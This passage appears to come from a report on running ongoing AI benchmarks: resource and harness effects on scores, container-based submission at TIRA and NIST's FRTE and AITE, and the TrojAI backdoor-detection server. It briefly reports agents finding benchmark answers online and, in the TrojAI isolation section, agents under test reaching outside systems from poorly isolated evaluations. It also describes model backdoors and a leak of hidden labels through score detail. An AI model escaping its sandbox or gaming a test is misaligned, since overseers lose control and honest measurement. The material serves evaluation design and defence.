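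The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each, and giving them five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic replicated the main finding on several of its own models but didn't rigorously test other companies' models. It competes on these leaderboards, so an independent replication would be useful. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because its API was slower at busy times, but didn't measure this.

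Anthropic recommends giving each task's container a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the machine stops it. It advises setting the two close enough that scores at both levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met that condition. Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators document and match the configurations.

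Terminal-Bench adopted the calibration method for version 4.0, in August 2026. It now allows eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely run out of time. This generous limit removes an arbitrary cause of failure, but it also favours systems that use a lot of resources. A score alone doesn't show how much they use. In their leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

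The same release introduced a numbering rule that a standing testbed could copy. A version number has three parts, and the part that changes tells users what to do with old results:

1. If the first number changes, someone has to run the systems again. New tasks, reworded prompts and different resource limits all count.
2. If the second changes, rescoring the saved outputs is enough. This applies when the maintainers correct the program that checks the answers.
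3. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid, as after a correction to the documentation.

Treating resource limits as a change of the first kind fits Anthropic's results, which also show a weakness of relying on one reference system. If the operator tightened the memory limit, a frozen agent that uses little memory would keep its score, while competitors whose methods need more memory would lose points. The operator would therefore need several reference systems that work in different ways.

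### Scaffolds and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects by running 9 models on 9 benchmarks with a single harness, in some cases with more than one scaffold. They made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, and cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

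Changing the scaffold often changed the outcome. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models were more accurate with SeeAct. An operator who made either scaffold the common standard would have unintentionally favoured one company. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 on that benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

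Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to repeat most runs, so they have no margins of error for most of these comparisons. This makes it hard to interpret their finding that more reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 cases, since differences of a point or two could be noise. The consistent pattern across the scaffold comparisons is stronger evidence than any single result. An evaluation averaged $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, so sixteen runs of a reference system, eight before an update and eight after, would cost about $200 on the first and more than $7,000 on the second.

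The project also recorded problems with models that ran on other companies' servers. Together AI, which hosts models for customers, began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day of its release, so results from before and after that day come from different models. Some services that route requests to several hosts could supply versions of a model with weights stored at different levels of precision. OpenAI dropped a setting from its API for two new models, which broke several scaffolds. A reference system that runs through an API therefore can't show whether the testbed has shifted, because the model may have changed instead.

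Automated searches of the logs found problems that weren't visible in the scores. In eight cases on one benchmark, agents with web access found the correct answers online, either in the published data set or in a paper. One scaffold supplied with a customer-service benchmark contained examples from the test itself, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs. In three benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents might have failed anyway, so this percentage doesn't measure how much the obstacles lowered the scores.

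### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* when OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026. It reports scores on the hidden games of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

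The two harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form only the model's developer can read, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from the shorter version. This difference mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

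ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is fair to competitors because it gives every model the same minimal interface, which no provider has shaped to suit its own product. The harness also suits a shared testbed because its notes are visible, giving an auditor more to examine than the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning private.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI argued for testing with the provider's own set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from scratch each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve it. With that reasoning kept and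 compaction switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. On this view, the common harness tests the model in a weakened form that no customer would use.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion and tested only its own model, on public games. ARC Prize's later runs on hidden games support the technical point, since preserving the reasoning made a large difference there too, but they do not establish that a provider's harness is fairer for ranking. Results from Kapoor and colleagues suggest that no common scaffold is neutral. With custom scaffolds, though, the comparison is between whole products, including how much work each company has put into its adapter.

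Either kind of score is a fair basis for ranking if all the competitors are ranked on the same kind. For the Provider Adapter, every developer must have the same chance to supply one, with equal notice and the same limits on tools and spending. An operator who can't offer that should rank systems on the common harness and publish the other score beside it. ARC Prize now reports both, clearly labelled. Astra's Provider Adapter scores also leave almost no room for a better system to show its lead, because they all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%. Its Standard harness scores run from 17.5% to 62.7%.

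TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, mixed up the columns anyway and compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure was 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

### Keeping old entries runnable: TIRA and TIREx

To rerun a competitor's old entry after a change to the testbed, the operator needs a copy that still works. TIRA, the German platform for academic contests, has built its whole process around this. Fröbe, Wiegmann and colleagues, in *Continuous Integration for Reproducible Shared Tasks with TIRA.io*, describe it as follows:

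1. A participant puts the system and everything it needs into a container, tests it on public data and uploads it to a private store.
2. TIRA registers the container together with the exact command that starts it, and labels this pair so that nobody can alter it later. A participant who finds a mistake has to add a new version.
3. The container runs on the hidden test questions without internet access and without the answers.
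4. A second container, supplied by the organisers, compares the output with the answers.
5. TIRA saves the output, logs and scores in a version-controlled archive, which the organisers can publish after the contest.

Cutting off the internet keeps the questions private and the answers out of reach. It also forces the participant to include every component, because a program that tries to download a missing one will fail immediately instead of five years later.

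*The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, 2023) reports that of seven search systems from a 2015 reproducibility challenge, only one still reproduced its results without help four years later. Researchers could repair two more by hand. The others mostly failed because they relied on outside components that were no longer available, or because the operating system had changed. TIRA originally used virtual machines. When its operators reran the stored software on a large scale, small variations in the data format broke programs, and someone had to fix the bugs inside the machines.

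The 2023 paper presents TIREx, a version of TIRA for search engines. To demonstrate it, Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues ran 50 standard search methods on 32 tasks covering 1.9 billion documents in total. All 1,600 runs finished unattended in less than a week on a university cluster with 1,620 processor cores and 24 graphics processors.

The same containers ranked differently on different test collections. The neural network methods had learned from MS MARCO, a large set of web searches, and on that collection they clearly beat older methods that match words. On three other collections, including one of medical abstracts, a word-matching method came first. Among the word-matching methods, the gap between best and worst was large on some collections and negligible on others.

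The runs also showed that containers fix the software but not the hardware. The cluster's graphics processors had 8 gigabytes of memory. Three of the methods ran out of memory on a few tasks, and the largest, with 3 billion parameters, failed on all of them until the team added processors with 40 gigabytes. TIRA records the hardware used for each result, so readers can at least see such differences.

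This tested scale and portability more than whether old containers still run. The 50 methods were well-known ones that the researchers had packaged themselves with default settings, not entries that competitors had submitted years before. Records from testbeds that have kept containers for years, such as the TrojAI server, would be better evidence of how long containers keep working. Models with 3 billion parameters are also tiny by current commercial standards, and a container without internet access can't call a larger model that stays with its developer.

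### The container rules in NIST's text challenge

NIST's GenAI Text Challenge tests both systems that write text and systems that detect machine-written text. Under the February 2026 evaluation plan (NIST, 2026), participants submit a container with all model weights and other files inside, and NIST runs it on its own servers with the network off. The program can read the test questions from one folder and write its results to another, and NIST disqualifies anyone who tries to get around the isolation.

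The plan also requires deterministic behaviour: identical inputs must produce identical outputs "if applicable", and participants must fix settings such as temperature and switch off any other source of randomness. The experiments at temperature 0 suggest that removing the other sources of randomness is the difficult part. Fixing the settings is easy, but participants who bring their own model also have to make its arithmetic repeatable. The plan doesn't specify how much two runs can differ and still count as the same.

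NIST makes an exception for systems that combine their own software with a commercial model. It publishes a list of approved models in advance, and the plan mentions GPT, Claude and Gemini as possible examples. The container may contact only those models. NIST supplies the access keys when the program starts, and the program may not store or record them. Entrants must add something substantial, such as a document search or a further stage of processing, rather than just pass the questions to a commercial model and return its answers.

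*The KIMERA Infrastructure* (Pasin and Ferro, 2025) describes a contest that required access to real quantum computers, but the organisers couldn't share their keys with participants. Their platform adds the key to each request, enforces a quota and logs usage. It handled 8,059 submissions from 12 teams in two years. Pasin and Ferro also call for identical hardware on all machines and fixed resource limits for each component, so that speed measurements are comparable.

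Neither arrangement freezes the remote service, so NIST could store an entrant's container and still be unable to rerun the entry later. The organisers also plan to run unmodified commercial models for comparison, but these could serve as reference systems during the challenge only if their providers don't change them. The second and last phase is scheduled for October 2026, so it is too early to tell how well the rules work.

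## Operating record: NIST's standing tests of face recognition and of general AI models

NIST's text challenge is too new to have much of a track record, but its face recognition test has taken submissions since February 2017. NIST now calls it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE); older documents call it the Face Recognition Vendor Test. A sister programme, the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), follows the same submission procedures and covers tasks such as estimating age or judging photo quality. In July 2026 NIST opened AITE, which applies a similar arrangement to AI models in general.

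FRTE has two main tracks. In the one-to-one track, software decides whether two photos show the same person, as a border gate does with a traveller and a passport. In the one-to-many track, it searches a large collection of photos for a person, as police do with mugshots.

### From signature to published result

A company entering the one-to-one track of NIST's face recognition test first signs an agreement. The version for the one-to-many track, *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), required signatures from someone with the authority to commit the company and someone who knew the software well. NIST wanted the signed paper originals with business cards attached, and turned away applicants who wrote from generic e-mail addresses such as Gmail. It publishes all results under the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw without leaving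 a record only before NIST receives its software.

These rules keep the tests fair. The signatures help NIST enforce its rate limit, and publishing all results prevents developers from showing only their lucky ones.

In return, NIST promises to treat the software as proprietary business information and to give it to no third party without written permission. It may use the software only for the test and to rerun earlier tests if errors are found, which supports reproducibility. The confidentiality makes companies willing to take part, but it also makes scores harder to audit, because outside auditors can't get the software from NIST. NIST warns that federal rules may still require it to disclose preliminary test data.

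Acme then wraps its software in the C++ functions that *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies for every entrant. One function turns a photo into a template, a compact numerical record of the face in a format Acme chooses. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. Acme sends a compiled library, so NIST never sees the source code.

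The interface document also limits the median time on one processor core to 1.5 seconds for making a template from a small photo and 0.1 milliseconds for comparing two templates. For fairness, the functions and limits are the same for everyone. The document includes a dated list of its revisions, which helps an auditor find out which rules applied to an old entry.

Before sending NIST anything, Acme runs the library through NIST's validation package. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST's instructions for a related test, gives the purpose of validation as consistent output between the developer's run and NIST's own. Validation protects reproducibility more directly than any other step. It probably helps availability too, since a library that crashes on Acme's machines never reaches the queue.

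Acme encrypts the file produced by the validation package with NIST's public key, so that only NIST can open it, and signs it with its own key. The agreement contains a fingerprint of Acme's key (a short code that identifies it), and NIST rejects any package that doesn't match. This prevents anyone else from entering in Acme's name and lets an auditor trace each result to a signed agreement. NIST publishes a separate key for each of its biometric tests and accepts no responsibility for files that arrive unencrypted. Acme uploads the encrypted file to a service such as Google Drive and sends NIST the link.

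NIST tests entries in the order they arrive and charges nothing, so a start-up waits no longer than a large company. This protects fairness and availability, although a free service depends on public money. Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation* reported that the four-month rate limit was 120 days when the test opened. The limit slows overfitting and keeps any one developer from crowding the queue.

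Published results carry the developer's name and a three-digit number, which starts at 000 and rises by one each time the developer sends a library. Readers can therefore estimate how many attempts a developer made before getting a good score. In March 2026, for example, the American company ROC had an entry numbered 020. If ROC has followed the rule throughout, it had sent NIST 21 libraries by then, some of which may have been replacements for faulty ones.

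Auditability is the least protected of the four properties. Outsiders can read the interface, the revision history and the reports, but they can't recompute a score because both the photos and the software are secret. Acme can't recompute one either, and can only confirm that its library behaved the same way on the validation material.

### What nine years of results show

The test's one-to-one report covered 148 algorithms from about 95 vendors in September 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*. By March 2026 the number had passed 350, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

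Face recognition software accepts two photos as the same person if their similarity score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between different people but increases false rejections of genuine pairs. To rank the algorithms, NIST by default sets each one's threshold so that one in a million comparisons of different people produces a false match, then publishes the share of genuine pairs that the algorithm rejects.

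Measuring a false match rate of one in a million takes many comparisons. With 100 million independent ones, NIST would expect about 100 false matches, enough to fix the rate to within about 10%. At 0.1 milliseconds each, those comparisons take less than three hours on one processor core. At 5 milliseconds, the limit until March 2021, they could have taken almost six days. Grother and colleagues list the change without giving a reason, but NIST would have needed it to test hundreds of entries and return results as quickly as it promised.

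The long series shows how much the software improved. In the slides *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (2025), Patrick Grother of NIST plotted the false rejection rates of algorithms against their delivery dates. The rates ranged from 28% down to less than 0.2%. At a border gate, the worst of these algorithms would turn away 280 of every 1,000 genuine travellers, and the best would turn away fewer than two. Grother warns that an old algorithm is a risk and advises agencies that use the technology to write contracts that let them replace it.

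With three entries a year, a gain that large can't come from luck or from adapting to the test, but some of it could come from a rule change. In June 2020 NIST raised the time limit for making a template from 1 second to 1.5, so newer algorithms may do more computing per photo. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering rule, a new resource limit would be a reason to run every system again. NIST recorded the change as version 4.0.1 of the interface document, the smallest version increment it uses.

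Progress has been uneven. When NIST resumed its image-quality tests in September 2025, several algorithms from 2022 and 2023 were still in the top five in multiple categories. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* interpreted this as a sign that quality assessment is improving only gradually. Such slow progress is easy to see when an ongoing test keeps old entries on the same leaderboard.

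The mugshot search test may be reaching its limit. Grother's slides show lower error rates than in 2018, but the curve "hits a wall" because some pairs of different people score as high as pairs of the same person. He raises the possibility that these are twins. If so, a better algorithm could do little about them, and this part of the test would no longer distinguish the leading algorithms.

NIST responds by adding harder material. Grother lists infrared images, more photos in profile, larger collections to search and photos taken more than 20 years apart. Current tests use gaps of 10 and 12 years, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*.

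A single rank can mislead, because NIST scores each algorithm on several sets of photos. ROC's entry of March 2026 had the fourth-lowest false rejection rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photos, but came 14th when one photo showed the face turned by 45 degrees or more. Differences in accuracy are also small over much of the table. Iris ID, a newcomer, ranked 112th on its best set of photos, with a false rejection rate of 1.08%, so the more than one hundred algorithms ahead of it differed by at most about one percentage point on that set. For many uses, price, speed or performance with the buyer's own cameras probably matters more than rank in choosing among them.

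### The pause of 2025

NIST closed FRTE, FATE and its iris recognition test from early August to 8 September 2025 to renew the computing infrastructure and add new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. NIST announced the reopening date in advance and met it. A developer whose four-month wait ended in August had to wait only a few more weeks. A separate interruption came that autumn, when federal funding lapsed and NIST accepted web forms without answering them.

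The harder problem was comparing scores from before and after the closure, because new machines and new data arrived together. An operator most needs a reference system when both change at once. Biometric Update's reports on the closure and the reopening do not describe how NIST linked the two sets of scores.

FRTE's design still gives some protection. NIST holds the compiled libraries, so it could have rerun a few old entries on the old photos using the new machines. Any change in score beyond small rounding differences would have revealed a shift. The time measurements would certainly change, and an algorithm close to a time limit on the old machines might now meet it comfortably.

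New data are easier to handle because NIST reports each set of photos separately. It can add a column to the table for a new set without changing the older columns. It did this in January 2025, when it added a set of kiosk photos to the leaderboard in its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. NIST must then run old entries on the new photos before anyone can compare those entries with later ones. The 2021 agreement probably permits such runs, because it lets NIST use a submission for the agreed test and gives the test details on the website priority over its own text.

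NIST could have answered the question by publishing a short note on how many old algorithms it reran after the upgrade, on which photos, and how far the largest score moved. This would not have exposed any photo or any developer's software.

### Prototypes and products

An FRTE score is for the library that a developer sent to NIST. Under the 2021 agreement, that library needn't be on sale or in use, as long as it is a stable program that follows the test plan. A developer could submit a large, slow model that just meets the time limit and sell a smaller one that runs on a phone. It could also keep updating the product, so that the installed version differs from the tested one. Allowing prototypes makes the test more useful to researchers and to companies with new ideas, but buyers have to work out for themselves whether the score applies to what they are buying.

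Companies still advertise their results. ROC (2025) called FRTE the national benchmark for face recognition and cited its results as a sign that its products "perform with high accuracy across every scenario". Paravision, another vendor, claimed the best overall result among companies from the Americas and Europe in July 2025. These announcements suggest that vendors expect buyers to treat a high rank as a qualification, but they aren't evidence of how agencies choose. The agreement requires companies that cite their results to add that NIST doesn't endorse any product. It also states that participants get no special consideration for future contracts.

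NIST has been planning to address the gap. Grother announced a report on traceability, the link between the prototypes in the test and the algorithms in the field, along with "cheat sheets" for reading the results. His April 2025 slides still listed a guideline connecting laboratory tests with deployed ones as forthcoming.

The validation step suggests how a buyer could check that a purchased product uses the algorithm NIST tested. If the buyer ran a fixed set of photos through both the tested library and the product, identical similarity scores would be good evidence that the algorithms are the same. The vendor would have to give the buyer access to both, and the buyer would have to repeat the check after every update. Even with a perfect match, NIST's results would only show how the product performs on NIST's photos, so a shop with poor lighting would still need its own test.

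### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) announced AITE on 27 July 2026. Like FRTE, AITE has hidden data and a neutral operator, but it is not limited to one technology. Tasks can come from any field, and the first tasks use vision language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text.

Organisations can join as model providers or data providers. A model provider submits a model and learns how it and its rivals perform on the same data across a growing number of tasks. A data provider contributes a task and an original dataset that others cannot access, and receives careful measurements of how leading models perform on the task. The second role could suit a laboratory or public agency that wants to know which model can do its work but cannot run a proper test itself.

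The role of data provider also deals with a shortage that limits the renewal of hidden tests, the lack of anyone who regularly produces expert-checked questions. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, fully automated, with enough security for sensitive operational data from government agencies. AITE is to get there in four phases:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of new tests and models and practises working with outside collaborators.
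2. It accepts a small number and widens the range of tasks and evaluation methods.
3. It accepts a large number and concentrates on scale.
4. It continues to grow in line with new needs.

NIST has set no dates for the phases, whose timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. Anyone who accepts the rules may apply to AITE, but it is small for now. In every phase, NIST handles models first come, first served, as capacity allows. In the early phases it also chooses among data providers, based on how easy their tests would be to add and how much impact they would have.

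NIST promises a public leaderboard with the name of each model, its scores and their uncertainty, and summary reports at least once a year. In its overview, NIST promises results for all submitted systems, but in its road map it promises them for each "eligible" model and doesn't define the word. If a developer could have a poor result ruled ineligible, the leaderboard would lose the protection that FRTE gets from publishing every result.

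### Three tests and one model

AITE opened with three tests. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) concerns tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. The model receives part of a measurement diagram and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. In NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data with a list of supposed variants and determines whether the list is entirely correct. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) tests whether a model can detect from several video frames that an emergency is under way.

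In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one entry, "Example Model 1", which the overview describes only as an open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests. The table's last column gives the score of a model that ignores the image and always returns the same answer. These scores are calculated from the scoring formulas, not taken from NIST's page.

| Test | Trials | Score | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Constant answer |
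|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22 |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Weighted sum of two error rates | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | The smaller of the two weights |

Example Model 1 did worse than a constant answer on two of the three tests. On the quantum dot test, a model that always gave each of the three states a probability of one third would have a mean squared error of (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9, or about 0.22, when the label is a single state such as "one dot". Its error would be smaller if the label were uncertain. Example Model 1's whole interval lies above 0.22.

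On the genome test, a model that always replies "all correct" misses 100% of the faulty lists and raises false alarms on 0% of the correct ones, for an average error rate of 0.5. Example Model 1 scored significantly worse, so reversing all its answers would have improved its score to about 0.44. It may have systematically misread the images or misunderstood the question, or a fault in the harness may have caused its replies to be read incorrectly. NIST gives no explanation. The dates suggest a trial run, because NIST lists the submission under 1 May 2026, four weeks before the date on the test specifications.

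The results are therefore almost no evidence of what good models can do, but they do show that a leaderboard needs a baseline. A reader who sees 0.27 for quantum dots and 0.5606 for genomes can't tell that both scores are worse than a model could get without looking at the image. CAMEO, the protein structure test, runs fixed baseline programs alongside its entrants, and AITE could do the same with almost no extra effort.

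The public safety score is hard to judge without knowing how the test weighs missed emergencies against false alarms. Its interval is also very wide, with the upper end more than three times the lower. This is likely because only some of the 3,000 trials show an emergency, which would leave far fewer trials for estimating the rate of missed ones. A much better model could still have an interval that overlaps this one, although a direct comparison on the same frames would be more sensitive.

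NIST calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. This usually means drawing a new test of the same size at random from the existing items, with some items repeated and others left out, recomputing the score, and repeating the process many times. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the choice of items. It indicates how the model might do on similar images, but not how much its answers would change in another run. The genome and quantum dot specifications describe asking the model about each image once.

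The intervals also do not apply to other tasks. In the questions and answers for its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, though it thinks some generalisation may become possible once there are many tests.

Outsiders have to rely on brief descriptions to judge the quality of the answer key. An algorithm built on known physics produced the quantum dot labels, and four experts independently confirmed them by eye. The genome labels come from combining several sequencing technologies, with expert confirmation and a further spot check of the data. NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome, so a model's error rate there will probably be higher than its error rate on the whole genome.

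### What AITE takes from FRTE, and what it changes

NIST ran hidden tests outside biometrics before AITE. By 2021, under its *ActEV 2021 SDL Evaluation Plan* (2021), it was testing how well participants' software detected activities in surveillance footage, running the programs on sequestered video and ranking them on a public leaderboard. AITE differs from both ActEV and the biometric tests in the range and source of its tasks.

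| | FRTE | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A compiled library written for the test | Any model that fits the interface |
| Source of test data | NIST's own collections | Data providers |
| Order of testing | First come, first served | First come, first served |
| Limit on entries | One every four months | None in the overview or road map |
| Protection of submissions | Proprietary business information | Controlled unclassified information |
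| Entries | More than 350 in the one-to-one track (March 2026) | One example model (August 2026) |

The largest open question is where the models run. NIST accepts any model that can follow its API, which could mean that NIST runs the program itself, as in FRTE, or sends requests to a company's servers. The road map, overview and question-and-answer page don't specify which.

NIST's promise to protect submitted models suggests that it expects to hold at least some of them. But NIST also wants to test leading models from industry, and it could reach many of those only remotely, which would expose the test questions to the companies. The images for the quantum dot and genome tests total about 1.6 gigabytes, which a company could store at negligible cost. Hardware that could hide the models from NIST and the questions from the companies is still at the pilot stage.

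Outside data create a conflict of interest that FRTE doesn't have. The data provider knows the questions and answers, and may also build models or have a partner that does. The overview and the road map contain no rule against a provider entering a model on its own task. NIST could require providers to declare such links, or mark the affected results on the leaderboard.

General models also make it harder to treat competitors alike. Developers write FRTE libraries for the test, and the interface specifies how to handle awkward cases. If the software finds no face in a photo, for instance, it must return an error code and still produce a template that the comparison function can process. An AITE model answers in text. The quantum dot specification uses one fixed prompt for every model and describes the output as three numbers, but it has no rule for a reply that contains only two numbers or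 includes a paragraph of explanation. How NIST handles such replies will favour some models over others, so the specification should state the rule.

The missing rate limit matters less while NIST accepts only a handful of models. It would matter more in the later phases, especially for the 641 quantum dot images, because repeated submissions make a small test unreliable sooner.

AITE numbers its datasets and keeps a change log for each specification. NIST plans to make the tasks harder as models improve. For example, it plans to extend the quantum dot test towards controlling devices with less human help. FRTE's practice of reporting each dataset separately would suit AITE. If NIST merged old and new tasks into one score, it would have to rerun every earlier model, and it may not have them all.

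AITE has not yet shown that it can attract outside developers. Face recognition vendors can use their FRTE results in advertising, and governments are important customers in that market. Developers of general AI models already have many public leaderboards to cite, and a score on genome images would not obviously help most of them sell their models. The data providers may be the stronger attraction, because a company that hopes to sell to hospitals or emergency services has a reason to enter a test built on their data.

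## Operating record: the TrojAI test server

The US government paid the TrojAI test server's first entrants, so unlike AITE's entrants, they did not have to be persuaded to take part. In 2020 the intelligence research agency IARPA began funding several research teams to compete, and NIST ran the server that scored their work. The teams submitted detectors, programs that examine an AI model and estimate the probability that someone has hidden a backdoor in it. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch on an image, but otherwise leaves it working normally.

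*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the server in detail. People who ran the programme or took part in it wrote the report, but anyone can read the harness's source code. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds from June 2020 to December 2024, not counting a round 0. Each round had its own set of models to examine. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added other kinds, including large language models and small cybersecurity models. NIST closed the early rounds but later kept all rounds open to submissions, which made the server an ongoing evaluation.

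### From upload to leaderboard

A submission goes through these steps:

1. The team packages its detector in a Singularity container, a format that produces a single file and runs without administrator rights. It uploads the file to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account.
2. About every ten minutes, a scheduler on NIST's machine starts the harness, which checks that account for new files and adds them to a queue.
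3. When the team's waiting period is over and a slot is free, the host computer assigns the job its own virtual machine, copies the container into it and runs it with the network cut off.
4. The container runs once for each hidden model and writes one number, the probability that the model has a backdoor.
5. The host copies the results to network storage and releases the virtual machine.
6. At its next launch, the harness calculates the scores and, if anything has changed, rebuilds the leaderboard page and uploads it to a public web host. The page shows when it was last updated and whether each virtual machine is idle, running or down.

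The harness keeps no state of its own. At each launch it reads the records of queued and finished jobs from network storage, and only one copy runs at a time. Reese and colleagues don't explain the choice, but its benefits are fairly clear. After a crash or restart, the next launch can carry on from the stored records. Running a single copy prevents two copies from starting the same job. An auditor can also find the history of every submission in one place.

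NIST's security policy forbids incoming connections, so the harness has to start all communication. Anyone on the internet can attack a server that accepts uploads directly. TrojAI's participants contact only Google and the web host, where the harness collects and delivers files. This makes the process slower. A team whose container won't start has to upload a new version, wait for the next launch and the run, and then wait for the page and the logs.

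The waiting period between submissions was roughly 12 hours, but the queue could make it longer. NIST's *System Architecture* describes three slots for official evaluations, each with a limit of 36 hours per job, or 15 minutes per model on a test set of 144 models. If every detector had used its full time, the server would have finished only two a day. In practice many were faster. On the leaderboard for repairing language models, the best runs took between about 4.5 and 19 hours.

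Under the rules in NIST's *Submission*, if a detector crashes or runs out of time, the harness enters a probability of 0.5 for every missing answer, so those answers are scored as guesses.

### Running code that nobody has inspected

NIST does not check what is inside the containers, because checking would be slow and not very reliable. A container can hold a whole software environment, including trained neural networks that nobody can read like ordinary code. Each team has to name a contact at its institution when it registers, so that NIST knows whom to call if a container does something unusual. The harness ignores files from unregistered addresses. A university or company with a reputation to protect has good reason not to submit anything malicious, but the contact can't stop a harmful program while it is running, so the server has to rely on isolation for that.

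A container alone is a weak barrier because it shares the core of its host's operating system. NIST therefore runs each container inside a virtual machine with its own processor cores, memory, disk and graphics processor. This keeps one team's detector from tampering with another's and mostly keeps it from slowing the other down. The virtual machine can reach the host over an internal network, but the harness disables its connection to the internet and the rest of NIST while a container is running. Isolation also protects third parties. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems from evaluations that were not properly isolated.

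Isolation also protects the hidden data. The test data are read-only, and the detector's scratch folder is empty at the start of each model and deleted at the end, so the detector can't use it to pass information from one model to the next. A detector could print hidden data into its log, which goes back to the team by Google Drive, so NIST suppresses the container's own log output during official evaluations.

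NIST left teams one way to learn which hidden models are poisoned. After each run, a team receives counts of its detector's right and wrong verdicts at every alarm threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. It can subtract the counts at neighbouring thresholds to work out how many clean and how many poisoned models received each probability. If its detector gave each hidden model a different probability, the team could turn these counts into something close to an answer key. A testbed that needs to keep its data secret for years should probably send back less detail.

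### Splits for debugging and for official results

A team chooses one of four data splits by putting its name in the container's file name.

| Split | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | A few public training models, with a 30-minute limit | Finding out whether the container runs on NIST's machines |
| Train | The public training models | Showing how much better a detector does on models its developers have seen |
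| Dev | The hidden test models | Scoring experimental detectors without checking the interface |
| Test | The same hidden test models | Official results |

The smoke test lets a team find a missing library or a wrong file path without using up an official evaluation. It has its own queue, so broken containers don't delay working ones, and it reveals nothing about the hidden data.

NIST rarely needed teams to submit to the train split, because the harness automatically ran official submissions on the training models too. A detector that did much better on these than on the test models had probably memorised its training data.

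The dev and test splits keep experiments separate from official results, but they don't protect the hidden models from repeated use. Both splits run on the same models, so a dev score reveals as much about them as a test score. Separate models for dev would have been safer, but NIST would have had to build more.

NIST also kept a holdout set, a second group of hidden models that teams couldn't submit detectors to. If a team had tuned its detector to the test models through repeated submissions, the detector would do worse on the holdout models. NIST ran the best detectors on this set in the early rounds. Once all rounds stayed open, it ran holdout tests whenever the staff thought them worthwhile.

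Keeping rounds open made auditing harder. After the first round ended, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* announced the publication of both the test and the holdout models, so outsiders could inspect them. NIST can't publish these models for a round that still accepts submissions without giving away the test.

### A common interface for later use

Official submissions had to follow a common interface, which centred on two paths, one to the model being examined and one for the answer. From Round 9 onwards, NIST also required detectors to load their adjustable settings from a file and state the permitted range of each one. Each detector also needed a "configure" mode, in which it learned from a new set of example models how to detect backdoors in similar models.

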